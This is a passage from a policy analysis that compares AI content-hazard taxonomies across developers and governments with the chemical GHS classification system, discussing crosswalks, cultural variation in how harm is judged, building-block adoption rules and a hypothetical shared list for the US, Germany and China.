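| AI Safety Governance Framework, first version | Probably cyberspace or cognitive risks | None of the seven headings is specific to reputation |
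| MIT AI Risk Repository | Risks that an AI system causes unintentionally | The repository classifies the type of risk, not this reply |
| AIAAIC | Nowhere, unless the media report it | The database records incidents |
| OpenAI usage policy, 2024 | Defamation, though the user has probably not broken the rule | The policy governs what users do |
| AIR 2024 | Defamation, in the branch for societal risks | The researchers made defamation a group of its own |

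The reply would not count as hate under AILuminate even if it also insulted the politician's party, because Ghosh and colleagues exclude political affiliation from that category. Other developers' policies would give different results. Google's policy for Gemma covered defamation, but its general policy for generative AI did not. Mistral, a French developer, had no rule on defamation and relied on a broad ban on illegal content.

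Among the government rules in AIR 2024, only China's mentioned damage to a person's reputation. In other countries, a politician defamed by a chatbot may still have a remedy under ordinary defamation law. But a negotiator who compared only AI rules would wrongly conclude that Western governments had no interest in the matter.

### Four kinds of conflict

Several of the differences in the table arise because the taxonomies classify different things. Suppose a rival's campaign manager requests the same false biography to send to voters. AILuminate still classifies it as defamation because the text is identical. The MIT repository now classifies the cause as human and intentional. NIST's information integrity category becomes relevant, and the campaign manager has broken OpenAI's rule. The EU Code might also apply if the model could produce such material persuasively enough and on a large enough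 scale to manipulate an election.

The chemical negotiators had less trouble deciding what to classify, because the major systems all classified substances and mixtures. In AI, even one organisation may need to classify several kinds of thing. MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark has a single privacy category, which covers what a chatbot writes. But an AI agent, which acts on a user's behalf, could violate someone's privacy by sending a file to the wrong company without writing anything objectionable. *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a separate draft taxonomy for agents.

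Taxonomies that classify the same unit may still define hazards differently. AILuminate and the Chinese standard both apply to generated content, and both cover medical advice. Under AILuminate, the advice must carry a disclaimer, and testers do not check whether it is accurate. The Chinese standard has an entry for gross inaccuracy in medical information services but none for a missing disclaimer. A dangerously wrong dose with a disclaimer could therefore pass AILuminate and fail the Chinese test, while a correct dose without a disclaimer could fail AILuminate and pass the Chinese test.

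The taxonomies also disagree about occupation. Ghosh and colleagues allow a response to demean people for their profession, whereas the Chinese list includes occupation-based discrimination. A chatbot's remark that all estate agents are liars could be acceptable under the first and a violation under the second. This is the nearest AI equivalent to a substance that one chemical scheme classified as highly toxic and another did not.

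Some boundaries are unclear within a single taxonomy. AILuminate's definition of defamation prohibits damaging falsehoods about the living and permits them about people who have been dead for at least 25 years, which leaves unclear whether they are permitted about a politician who died ten years ago. Khan and Prithula, who classify harms by victim as well as by type, include harm to the reputations of the dead and set no time limit.

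The taxonomies also differ in how finely they divide discrimination. The Chinese standard has separate entries for discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation and health, and a ninth for any other kind. AILuminate has one category for hate, and MLCommons excludes bias from the benchmark because detecting it requires longer or repeated conversations. AIR 2024 has 60 entries on discrimination. A developer whose model scored badly on one of the Chinese entries would know where to look for the fault, but a tester would need many more prompts to measure every entry reliably.

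Finally, some categories appear in only one country's documents. AIR 2024 found "disrupting social order" only in Chinese rules and in the policies of two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Baidu. The researchers noted that some of these restrictions amount to censorship. In its introduction to the Chinese standard's 2024 predecessor, CSET similarly described risks such as algorithmic bias and copyright infringement as widely recognised internationally, but the rules on answering questions about China's political system and history as specific to China.

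Like China, the EU has categories of its own. In AIR 2024, only the EU's rules covered AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of age, disability or social or economic situation. The Chinese standard has no separate entry for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, although MLCommons, NIST and the EU all have one. A Chinese tester could probably place instructions for making a nerve agent under endangering national security or other illegal content, so the gap may reflect how the drafters organised the list more than any disagreement about nerve agents. Negotiators would have to check this before treating a missing category as a dispute over values.

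### What crosswalks and machine-readable vocabularies can repair

A crosswalk is a table that matches the categories of one taxonomy to those of another. A useful one also records how well each pair matches. SKOS, a web standard for describing vocabularies, has separate labels for exact, close, broader, narrower and related matches. AILuminate's defamation category is a close match for defamation of reputation in the Chinese standard. It is only related to NIST's confabulation, because many confabulations damage nobody's reputation and a user can deliberately request defamatory text.

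Software can read such tables if their compilers give each category a fixed code. IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart* describes a tool that combines risks from AILuminate, AI 600-1, the MIT repository and several other sources. Golpayegani and colleagues developed a vocabulary for describing AI systems and their risks in the terms of the EU AI Act and international standards, then added it to the Data Privacy Vocabulary, which a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains. A company that documented a system in this form could search its records by risk and send them to a regulator without retyping them. The MIT repository is available only as spreadsheets, so linking its 1,725 risks to another system's codes takes more manual work.

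Crosswalks handle differences in granularity better than other conflicts, because detailed results can usually be combined into broader ones. Combining them accurately still requires the grades for each response. Suppose a tester finds six responses with ethnic discrimination, four with gender discrimination and two with age discrimination. The total number of discriminatory responses could be anywhere from six to 12, because one response can contain more than one kind. Splitting a broad result is harder, because nobody can divide a single score for hate into ethnicity, gender and age without rereading the responses.

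A crosswalk can warn users that two taxonomies draw a category's boundaries differently, but it cannot remove the difference. A note beside the two entries on medical advice could explain that one depends on a disclaimer and the other on accuracy. Users still could not convert a score on one test into a score on the other, because the testers looked for different things and would have to grade the responses again.

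A fixed code can also have different meanings in different documents. The software company Akka labels its own tests with AILuminate's categories, and Akka's *Rules and hazards* gives defamation a separate code. But Akka's *Hazard reference* includes "defamation of others" in its description of nonviolent crimes, while the description by Ghosh and colleagues does not. A customer who relied on Akka's description could file the false biography under nonviolent crimes while another filed it under defamation, and their software would exchange the results without an error message.

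Taxonomies that classify different units need a different kind of link. A database could connect a false biography to the model that wrote it, the user who requested it and the news report that followed, which would help an investigator trace what happened. However, a model's 2% violation rate for defamation does not measure its ability to manipulate an election. That ability would need a separate assessment, even if a table matched the taxonomies' categories.

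When only one of two taxonomies has a category, a crosswalk between them should leave the other side blank, though compilers may feel pressure to fill it. For example, China's entry on harming the national image and AILuminate's defamation category both concern reputation, but AILuminate's category protects living people, not states. A developer that treated the two as equivalent would either block lawful political criticism in one country or fail a test in the other.

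## Whether an AI output is hazardous apart from its context

Chemists classify properties of a substance, such as acetone's flash point, which is the same in Singapore as in Britain, whereas the harm an AI output does can depend on who reads it, for what purpose, in which language and under which law. *Pluralis v0.1*, by Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026), gives the example of advice to pack an e-cigarette for a holiday, which is unremarkable in most countries but helps a traveller break the law in Singapore, Taiwan or India. If most AI outputs depend on context in this way, better definitions and crosswalks will not produce a shared taxonomy, because the categories would have nothing constant to describe.

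Whether an output seems hazardous can depend on the reader, even within one country. In an exchange from *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. The reply contains no offensive word. Of 104 American raters, 61 judged the conversation unsafe, 35 judged it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The groups are small and this is a single conversation, but the chatbot's sentence alone would not explain the difference.

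### What counts as an intrinsic property

The United Nations text describes a chemical's intrinsic properties as its capacity to interfere with normal biological processes and to burn, explode or corrode. In the ten principles as the OECD printed them in 2001, classification refers "only" to hazards arising from such properties. The current GHS replaces "only" with "principally". A footnote gives two kinds of exception, which are hazards from a chemical's physical state, such as its pressure or temperature, and hazards from substances that form when it reacts.

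Both exceptions have their own hazard classes. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, but a cylinder of compressed nitrogen is hazardous because it can burst. Calcium carbide gives off flammable acetylene when it gets wet. An explosive's classification can also depend on its packaging, so its data sheet should state the type and size of package that determined the classification. If a chemical slowly breaks down in water into something more toxic, the classifier should consider the new substance and how quickly it forms under normal environmental conditions.

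Ordinary toxicity also depends on which species is exposed. Sensitivity can vary between aquatic species by several orders of magnitude, and nobody can test them all. The GHS therefore uses fish, crustaceans and aquatic plants to represent the rest, and a chemical's classification is normally based on the most sensitive species tested. Calling toxicity "intrinsic" partly means that regulators have agreed on the test conditions and the test species.

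An AI taxonomy could specify some of the context in the same way. Evaluators could classify the lynching exchange as a whole, including the user's message, much as chemists classify calcium carbide with water in mind. They could also specify a language or a type of reader. But readers may disagree about whether a chatbot's reply has harmed anyone, whereas toxicologists in every country would agree on which fish had died. Choosing the most sensitive reader, as the GHS chooses the most sensitive species, would not help much, since somebody is likely to find almost any statement about religion or politics harmful.

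### The dispute over consumer labels

The chemical negotiators also argued about context. Some countries warned consumers about long-term hazards only if injury was likely from normal use or foreseeable misuse. Others held that consumers had a "right to know" about a hazard, however small the chance of injury. According to the ILO draft, a separate working party was still studying the question in February 2001.

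Each approach had practical arguments for it. People who learn that a glue contains a carcinogen can buy a different glue, and regulators may not be able to predict how people will use it at home. However, some research suggested that listing many possible hazards distracts consumers from the warnings most likely to prevent an injury.

The outcome was the optional annex on consumer labels. An authority that uses it may let companies omit a chronic hazard only if a cautious estimate of exposure shows that the risk is very low. Warnings about acute, physical and environmental hazards have to stay. The annex gives the example of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which recommends a cancer warning if foreseeable use would raise a person's lifetime risk of cancer by more than one in a million. For other chronic hazards, a company can start by assuming that someone uses the whole product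 in a day and absorbs all of the hazardous ingredient. If even that dose is below the acceptable daily intake, the label needs no warning.

The negotiators did not harmonise these calculations or agree on an acceptable level of risk. They recognised that the assumptions could fail, for instance when a builder uses a consumer paint every working day.

The parties could compromise in this way because they had already agreed on how to identify the hazard. A country that left the cancer warning off the glue's label would still classify the glue as a carcinogen. For AI outputs, the comparable question is how much people in different countries agree about harm before considering exposure.

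### How judgements of harm vary between countries

The most detailed comparison concerns social media posts. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (2021), surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. For 33 of 66 kinds of harmful content, each participant stated how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers used the answers to rank all 66 kinds in each country.

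The rankings had a good deal in common. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, the correlation between two countries ranged from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines. Countries agreed most about the worst and the mildest content and least about what lay between. For 18 of the 66 kinds, the highest and lowest national ranks were at least 33 places apart. The researchers also sorted the content into broader groups. The table shows the countries with the highest and lowest median rank for seven of these, with 1 as the most severe:

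| Group of content | Ranked most severe | Ranked least severe |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to vulnerable groups, such as children | United States, 5.5 | Egypt, 18.5 |
| Mass-scale harm, such as terrorism | Egypt, 15 | Turkey, 42 |
| Sexual content | Egypt, 21.5 | Vietnam, 43.5 |
| Violence | United States, 23 | Philippines, 46 |
| Regulated goods, such as marijuana | Vietnam, 23 | Egypt, 48.5 |
| Self-harm | Indonesia, 23.5 | Vietnam, 40.5 |
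| Platform abuse and spam | Indonesia and Vietnam, 56.5 | Egypt and Turkey, 61.5 |

Small differences in these ranks mean little, because only about 100 people in each country rated each kind of content. But sampling error is unlikely to explain all the gaps of 33 places or more. The scenarios also came from platform rules that Americans had largely written, and some scenarios may have changed meaning in translation.

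*Online Harassment in Majority Contexts*, a survey of nearly 4,000 people in 14 countries, found a similar mixture of agreement and disagreement. Participants in every country considered sharing sexual photos without consent harmful. Ratings of insults and rumours varied more, and people outside the United States saw greater harm in them, especially to a family's reputation. Participants in all the other countries perceived more harm from harassment overall than Americans did, so a taxonomy based on American ratings would probably understate the harm in most of them.

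In a study by Parrish and colleagues, local experts in Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan wrote prompts that paired a short question with a picture, each harmless on its own. In one, a user shows a clock and asks whether to give it as a present. The Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds almost the same as the one for attending a funeral, so a reply that recommends the gift is safe but culturally inappropriate. The e-cigarette advice is unsafe in Singapore, because the researchers count acts that are illegal under local law as unsafe. Fewer than 1% of the pairs appeared in more than one country's set. Since the experts were looking for local problems, that figure does not show how often such problems arise in ordinary use.

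### Disagreement about harm and about its severity

Two people can agree that an output is harmful but disagree about how harmful it is. The first judgement determines whether the output belongs in a hazard class, and the second determines its category within that class. The ranks in the eight-country survey mostly concern severity. Participants could enter a fine of zero for content they thought harmless, but the ranks do not show how many did.

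Yes-or-no judgements seem to be easier to agree on than graded ones. For *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), two native speakers from each country checked every test item. They agreed between 92.7% and 98.1% of the time on yes-or-no questions, including whether an item was harmful. They agreed only moderately when using a five-point scale to grade how specific or sensitive an item was to their country, scoring about 0.5 on a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the raw percentages do not allow for chance agreement and the graded questions were not about severity as such.

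Binary judgements also become difficult near the boundary between safe and harmful. Annotators for *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which covers South-East Asian languages and cultures, agreed strongly on clearly safe and clearly harmful items but much less on those labelled "sensitive". They also agreed less about AI responses than about users' prompts, which suggests that a taxonomy of outputs may be hard to apply consistently.

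National borders explain only some of this. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States rated the harm of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, assuming that an AI assistant would answer helpfully. They disagreed most about prompts of middling to high harm, such as a question about which objects academic literature most often records in cases of self-harm. Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' backgrounds and values explained about 2% on their own, or 7% when the researchers allowed these traits to interact. Content therefore mattered much more than the measured differences between raters, which gives some support to classifying by content. Most of the variation remained unexplained, although the researchers had deliberately chosen many borderline prompts.

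How much raters within a country agree can also vary by country. In the Pluralis project, three local raters judged each response. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was above 0.9 in Bangladesh and Singapore but between 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. Among Korean raters, it was above 0.9 for English prompts but about 0.5 for Korean ones. Different people rated the responses to the two sets of prompts, so the language may not be the reason.

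Severity is hard to agree on even after harm has occurred. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that curators of a public database of AI incidents often give the same incident different severity ratings. It proposes ranking harms by severity instead of giving them exact scores. This avoids false precision, but the survey of Facebook users suggests that countries would rank the harms differently.

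The measured gap in severity between two kinds of content also depends on how researchers ask about it. When American participants in that survey used a five-point scale, they rated child exploitation imagery 1.9 times as severe as clickbait. When they could name any sum of money, the ratio was almost 15. Chemical negotiators disagreed about where to divide the scale for acute toxicity, but they all measured it in milligrams per kilogram.

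### Classifying the system's tendency

One reply to the objection is to classify an AI system's tendency to produce harmful outputs rather than single sentences. Evaluators would test the system with a standard set of prompts, much as the GHS uses specified tests for physical hazards. With the prompts, language and settings fixed, the result would not depend on who was using the chatbot.

Parrish and colleagues provide some evidence that such tendencies are stable. They drew three responses from the same system for each of a sample of prompts and had experts rate them. The ratings matched for 80% to 97% of prompts on safety and 72% to 83% on cultural appropriateness, depending on the country and language. The samples were small, at 11 to 40 prompts per language.

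But someone still has to decide which responses count as harmful. Suppose a system recommends packing the e-cigarette in 30 out of 100 responses. Its violation rate is 30% under Singapore's law and zero under the criteria of a country where the device is legal, so the two countries will classify the system differently from the same test results.

The tendency can also change with the user. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) analysed 125,715 message-response pairs involving simulated users in psychological crises. The odds that a response improved the situation were about 24% lower for elderly users than for other adults, and 29% higher for users on low incomes than for those on high incomes. But demographics explained only 3.1% of the outcomes, and evaluators could deal with much of the problem by specifying a range of test users. A common test is most useful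 where countries already agree on which outputs are forbidden.

### Leaving the context to national law

Another reply is to copy the division of work in the GHS. The shared taxonomy would classify the content, and each country would decide what to do about it. Every country would classify a guide to growing cannabis as instructions for producing a drug, but Canada could allow it and Japan could ban it. Countries could also choose different remedies. According to the University of Michigan's *More harm perceived globally regarding online harassment*, an account of the 14-country survey, people in most countries outside the United States preferred compensation, apologies and the naming of offenders, and were less keen on removing content or banning users.

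An output can be classified as hazardous apart from its context when its content gives someone the means to cause harm. Accurate instructions for making a nerve agent remain dangerous after translation, whatever the first reader intends. A national authority could still permit a licensed laboratory to have them.

Classifying an output apart from its context works badly when the hazard depends on that context. Advice to give someone a clock as a gift, for example, is hazardous only because of Chinese custom. A statement that a politician took bribes has the same wording whether it is true or false, so an evaluator must check facts outside the text. Evaluators can attach some of this information to the output, but the more local law and custom they attach, the less of the classification other countries can reuse.

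Classifying speech as hazardous can also help justify banning it, whereas calling acetone flammable does not suggest that people should stop selling it. If an international taxonomy listed criticism of a government as a hazard, a censor could cite the listing as support for a ban, even if the taxonomy left the response to each country. Governments that protect such criticism would therefore have good reason to reject the category.

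The chemical compromise on labels also covered only chronic hazards in consumer products. An equivalent exception for AI would have to cover much of hate speech, sexual content and political falsehood. Countries could then publish the same category names while national law determined nearly everything the categories included.

### Keeping only the harms that countries judge alike

A smaller taxonomy could avoid many of these disputes by covering only harms whose severity varies little between countries. Jiang and colleagues found consensus on child exploitation and the killing of people, and suggested that uniform moderation might be advisable for such content. Negotiators could begin with these harms and leave disputed harms to optional or national categories.

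Choosing categories for their low variation, though, would favour clickbait and might exclude some of the content that governments most want to restrict. Clickbait was the most consistent item in the survey. Its national ranks differed by a single place because participants everywhere thought it trivial. Mass-scale harm, the group that includes terrorism, had a median rank of 15 in Egypt and 42 in Turkey.

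Child protection presents a more serious difficulty. The sexualisation of minors had a gap of 45 places between countries' rankings, tied with depictions of self-injury for the largest in the survey. The survey listed it separately from child exploitation imagery, but a single category for child sexual exploitation would probably include both. Negotiators who followed the survey strictly would have to split that category and discard part of it.

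They would have good reason not to, because participants may have understood the translated terms differently and a popular ranking does not measure the injury to a child. Jiang and colleagues themselves warn against treating users' perceptions as the gold standard for policy. Negotiators could use surveys to find likely disputes, then ask whether an output in each proposed category would give someone the same means of causing injury, or injure the same victim, in another country. Nerve-agent instructions, working ransomware and sexual images of real children would qualify. So would advice to take a dangerously wrong dose of medicine, even though its effect depends on whether the reader follows it. The advice about the clock would not qualify, and the e-cigarette would remain a matter for Singapore's customs law.

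## Settling disputes over which categories to include

Even if negotiators kept to harms that countries judge alike, they would disagree about which milder cases to cover. The chemical negotiators had the same problem. For example, pesticide regulators wanted a category for mild skin irritants, while transport regulators did not need cancer warnings on lorries. The negotiators resolved this by letting each authority choose which parts of the GHS to adopt, but not letting it rewrite those parts.

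### The building block rules

Paragraph 1.1.3.1.5 of the United Nations text treats every hazard class as a building block. A competent authority may leave out a whole class, such as carcinogenicity, but if it includes that class, it should use the shared criteria and label.

Each category within a class is also a block, but with restrictions:

- An authority that adopts a category should also adopt every more severe category in that class. It therefore always has Category 1, and its categories form an unbroken run from there.
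- It should not alter the cut-off values or other criteria.
- It may merge neighbouring sub-categories, such as 1A and 1B for carcinogens, but should keep the original numbers in the merged name.
- It should not merge categories if this would renumber the others.

The last restriction prevents the same category number from meaning different things in different countries. If a country merged Categories 2 and 3 for acute toxicity and renumbered the rest, its new Category 3 would be everyone else's Category 4.

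Two categories are exempt from the requirement for an unbroken run. One covers effects on or through breastfeeding, and the other covers temporary effects on an organ. Both describe a different kind of effect, so an authority can adopt or omit either one separately.

The categories for acute toxicity by mouth show how the rules work in practice. UNITAR's *Options for Legislation and Standard Setting to Implement the GHS* (2021) lists the categories that transport regulators and the EU left out. *Hazard communication*, the US workplace rule in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), shows which categories the United States chose.

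| Category | Oral LD50, mg/kg | Transport | EU | US workplaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 or less | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | above 5, up to 50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | above 50, up to 300 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | above 300, up to 2,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | above 2,000, up to 5,000 | No | No | No |

National systems used to rate a substance with an LD50 of 257 mg/kg anywhere from "toxic" to "non-toxic", but any authority that adopts Category 3 now places it there. Authorities also no longer disagree about how toxic a substance with an LD50 of 1,000 mg/kg is, though they still treat it differently. It needs a toxicity warning in an American factory but not on the lorry that delivers it.

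### Three disputes over chemical categories

Transport regulators left out the most. They don't cover cancer, genetic damage, harm to reproduction, allergic sensitisation or eye damage, and for acute toxicity by mouth they stop at an LD50 of 300 mg/kg. They may extend their coverage later, but only by adopting the next category and its standard label. The United Nations text calls choosing a new limit of 1,000 mg/kg "contrary to harmonization".

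The dispute over skin corrosion concerned detail. Transport regulators graded corrosive substances by how quickly they destroyed skin, while other authorities needed only to know that a substance was corrosive. The OECD group adopted a single category for substances that destroy skin tissue in at least one of three test animals after up to four hours of exposure. Authorities that want more detail can divide it into three:

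- 1A, for damage after three minutes or less;
- 1B, for damage after more than three minutes and up to an hour;
- 1C, for damage after more than one hour and up to four.

Together, the sub-categories cover exactly the same substances as the whole category, so an authority that uses the sub-categories and one that doesn't will agree on which substances are corrosive.

Skin irritation was harder, because the optional category affected how many substances needed a warning. Testers score the redness and swelling on each animal's skin. The EU had required an average score of 2.0 in at least two of three animals. The OECD group raised this to 2.3, partly to make room for an optional category of mild irritants, which starts at 1.5. In the group's sample of test data, 59% of chemicals counted as irritants under the EU's old criterion. Under the new score alone, 34% did, and another 34% were mild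 irritants.

An authority would therefore warn about more of the sample than the EU had if it adopted both categories (68%), but possibly less if it adopted only the main one. The group had also added other ways to qualify as an irritant, such as inflammation that lasted until the end of the test, so the main category's real share was above 34% by an unknown amount. The EU later left out the mild category. Unless the added criteria made up the difference, some substances lost their EU irritation warning, even though the first of the ten principles was that harmonisation should not reduce protection. Because the mild category was optional, the negotiators had been able to agree on 2.3 without agreeing on whether a score of 2.0 deserved a warning.

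The EU's other omissions are also at the mild end of their classes. They include Category 4 flammable liquids, which the US workplace rule covers. A liquid with a flash point of 70 °C is therefore a "combustible liquid" in an American workplace but has no flammability category in the EU.

### National additions

Authorities can also add hazards that the GHS does not cover. The US workplace rule has a residual group called "hazard not otherwise classified", for harmful effects that the evidence supports but that fit none of the rule's classes. A company may not use this group for an effect that has a class but either falls below its cut-off value or belongs to a category that the United States chose not to adopt, such as Category 5 for acute toxicity (eCFR). Without these limits, companies could reintroduce the omitted categories under another name and without fixed criteria.

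The same rule separately covers combustible dust and simple asphyxiants, gases that suffocate people by displacing oxygen. The EU has its own additions, including extra hazard statements for certain mixtures and tactile warnings on some packages. *Advancing quantitative hazard banding using expanded probabilistic reference doses* describes EU statements for chemicals that may disrupt hormones, with codes that begin with "EUH" to distinguish them from the standard ones. The EU created some hazard classes before the GHS had them, and *Impact of the new hazard classes in the CLP regulation* reports discussion of adding them to the GHS.

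Additional label text may give more detail about a standard hazard or describe one that the GHS does not yet include. It must not contradict the standard information, cast doubt on it or lower the standard of protection, and its position on the label should not make the standard information hard to find. For example, a supplier of acetone could add that the vapour collects near the floor, but could not print "safe in normal use" beside the flame symbol.

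### Whether optional blocks preserve the old differences

Critics argue that so much choice defeats the purpose of a common system. Nguyen (2017) reports that several commentators said putting the GHS into law had produced a "fractured" system. They cited countries' refusal to adopt certain features, but also the use of different editions and different readings of the rules. The building block approach causes neither of the last two. ICCA's *Case Studies to Support GHS Implementation* (2019), from the international association of chemical industry bodies, likewise lists building blocks as one of several reasons why national requirements differ, alongside others such as the cut-offs for mixtures and the scope of each country's regulations.

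Some of the remaining differences have commercial causes. US rules allow, but do not require, a company to state on its data sheet that a product is in Category 5 for acute toxicity. Salespeople may object that doing so will make the product look worse than a competitor's, according to a practitioner interviewed by the Product Stewardship Society (2017). Companies therefore often keep separate data sheets for different countries even when a combined one would be legal.

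The main defence of optional blocks is that the negotiations would have failed without them. Nobody can test this directly, but the OECD text gives it some support. Concerns had arisen at various times about whether the system would meet its users' needs, and the negotiators included enough sub-categories to accommodate the "fundamental needs" of the existing systems.

The alternatives also look worse. If the negotiators had dropped every category that some authority did not want, pesticide regulators would have lost their warnings about mild irritants. Making every category compulsory would have forced transport regulators to add warnings about cancer and other chronic effects. Transport regulators work through treaties, and UNITAR counts 166 parties to the main convention on safety at sea and 193 to the one on civil aviation. Persuading all those parties to add a warning they thought drivers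 and crews did not need would probably have taken years.

The differences that remain are also easier to manage than the old ones. A company can classify a product once under the full GHS, then remove the categories a country has not adopted. It could not do this when "highly toxic" covered different substances under different schemes.

This is a good argument for allowing options at the start, but a weaker one for keeping them indefinitely. The United Nations text encourages authorities in each sector to use the same set of categories worldwide, but sets no deadline. UNITAR notes that only transport has worldwide recommendations of this kind. Negotiators on an AI taxonomy could ask each authority to publish the categories it omits, with reasons, and to review those omissions whenever the shared text changes.

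### CSET's modular framework and its successors

AI researchers have tried a much looser form of modularity. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out the full version of CSET's framework. Users could add, define, combine or remove categories and choose their own definition of AI, but they were supposed to document every change so that others could trace it back to the common structure.

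Hoffmann and Frase allowed this freedom because definitions of harm often depend on local law and social norms, and because CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms than tangible ones. In one incident, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball. Some people might call this an inconvenience to viewers, and others might say the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress.

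Documentation can show why two users of such a framework report different numbers of incidents, but it doesn't make the numbers comparable. According to its project page, CSET applied its own version of the taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then discontinued the work.

Later schemes gave users less freedom. In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) proposed standard contents for mandatory incident reports. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) did something similar for the OECD in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They collected 88 possible reporting items from four sources, including a database that used CSET's taxonomy, and reduced them to 29. Seven of these are mandatory, including the type of harm and its severity. A person filing a report chooses from seven types of harm, such as physical, psychological or reputational, or selects "other"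 and explains. Organisations that run their own reporting systems can make more items mandatory.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* also builds on CSET's work. It has ten categories based on CSET's taxonomy and three new ones: psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Each has five levels of severity, and a language model grades every incident on the same scale. The tracker therefore keeps CSET's categories but drops its rule that users could redefine them.

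These schemes classify incidents, so they cannot be used directly as a list of output hazards. Perset and colleagues' arrangement of a few mandatory items and many optional ones could still be useful for such a list. Their "other" option would need a limit like the American one for chemicals, or people could use it to avoid a category whose definition they disliked.

### A six-category list for three jurisdictions

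Suppose negotiators drafted a list of six hazard classes, each with two categories, and the United States, Germany and China each decided what to adopt. The existing AI lists cover most of these hazards, though with different definitions. The last three columns show choices each country might plausibly make.

| Hazard class | Category 1 | Category 2 | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
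| Child sexual abuse material | Sexual image of a real child | Sexual image of an invented child | 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Help with mass-casualty weapons | Working instructions | Partial help, such as finding a controlled ingredient | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Fraud | Message ready to send to a particular victim | General script for deceiving people | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Hate speech | Call for violence against an ethnic or religious group | Claim that such a group is inferior | None | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
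| Defamation | False claim that a living person committed a serious crime | Other false claim that damages a person's reputation | None | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Political content | False instructions about when, where or how to vote | Statement that undermines confidence in the state | 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 |

All these choices follow the building block rules. The United States omits two classes and stops at Category 1 in two others. It could leave images of invented children to its obscenity law. China has to add a class for weapons, because its current standard has no separate entry for them.

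An evaluator could now test a chatbot once for all three countries. Suppose 1,000 responses include two in the weapons category, five in fraud, 12 in hate speech and eight in defamation, with no overlap. Germany would count all 27, a violation rate of 2.7%, while the United States would count seven, or 0.7%. The chatbot would look almost four times worse in Germany based on the same responses. Authorities should therefore publish results by category and avoid comparing totals between countries.

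The rules would also prevent some changes that these countries might want. Germany could not expand the hate speech class to include Holocaust denial, and China could not add occupation to the protected groups. Each would need a national category with its own name and code. If the negotiators copied the American limit on residual hazards, they would have to decide whether Holocaust denial was a separate hazard or a form of hate speech that did not meet the criteria for Category 2. If they treated it as hate speech, Germany could not add it as a residual hazard, and the negotiators might need an optional Category 3, like the one for mild skin irritants.

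In American law, public figures who sue for defamation must show that the speaker knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The United States could not attach this condition to the shared category, so in the example it omits the defamation class. It could include the class if the negotiators created separate categories for claims about private individuals and claims about public figures. But neither kind is clearly more severe, so an unbroken run of categories from worst to mildest would make little sense. Stand-alone categories, like the GHS category for effects through breastfeeding, would suit defamation better.

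### When a country objects to the listing itself

Category 2 of political content also complies with the building block rules, since the United States and Germany can leave it out. Both countries would probably still refuse to sign the text, because a censor elsewhere could cite the listing. Transport regulators, by contrast, had no use for the carcinogenicity class but did not object to its inclusion in the GHS.

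An option to omit therefore cannot settle this kind of dispute. Before offering that option, negotiators would need to exclude from the shared list any category that a participating government objects in principle to naming. China could keep its category as a national addition, with no judgment on it in the shared text. The GHS wording about hazards "not yet" in the system would be a poor model because it implies that national additions may eventually join the list. The remaining category, on false voting instructions, could go under a heading such as "election deception", so that the list would not present politics in general as hazardous.

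The test might also exclude part of the hate speech class. Much depends on what the list is for. The US government might accept a hate speech category in a voluntary testing standard, since MLCommons already has such a category, but reject it in a text meant for national law.

Omitting a category can also cause more trouble for AI than for chemicals. A country that leaves out carcinogenicity mostly deprives its own workers and consumers of a warning, whereas a chatbot based in a country that leaves out weapons instructions could still give them to users abroad. The GHS has no compulsory classes, but an AI agreement could require every participant to adopt Category 1 for weapons and for child sexual abuse material, and leave the rest optional.

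Omitting a category from the shared taxonomy may not protect speech if developers ignore the differences between national rules. A chemical company can print a separate data sheet for each market fairly cheaply, but an AI developer may find it simpler to run one filter everywhere, based on the longest national list. A chatbot could then refuse to discuss a subject with an American user even though no American rule restricts it.

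## How the GHS fixed its cut-off values

The building block rules let an authority leave out a GHS category but not move the cut-off between two categories. Negotiators therefore had reason to argue over each cut-off, since it would bind every authority that adopted the category. Acute oral toxicity is the clearest example. The older systems all measured it by the LD50 and disagreed only about where to divide that scale. AI testers do not yet have a comparable common scale.

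### The old bands and the new ones

The table gives the bands that applied before the GHS, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A packing group is the transport regulators' grade of danger, which determines how strong the packaging must be. The last column shows the classification of a substance with an LD50 of 250 mg/kg.

| System | Most severe band | Second band | Third band | Substance at 250 mg/kg |
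|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Very toxic: 25 or less | Toxic: above 25, up to 200 | Harmful: above 200, up to 2,000 | Harmful |
| US workplaces | Highly toxic: 50 or less | Toxic: above 50, up to 500 | None | Toxic |
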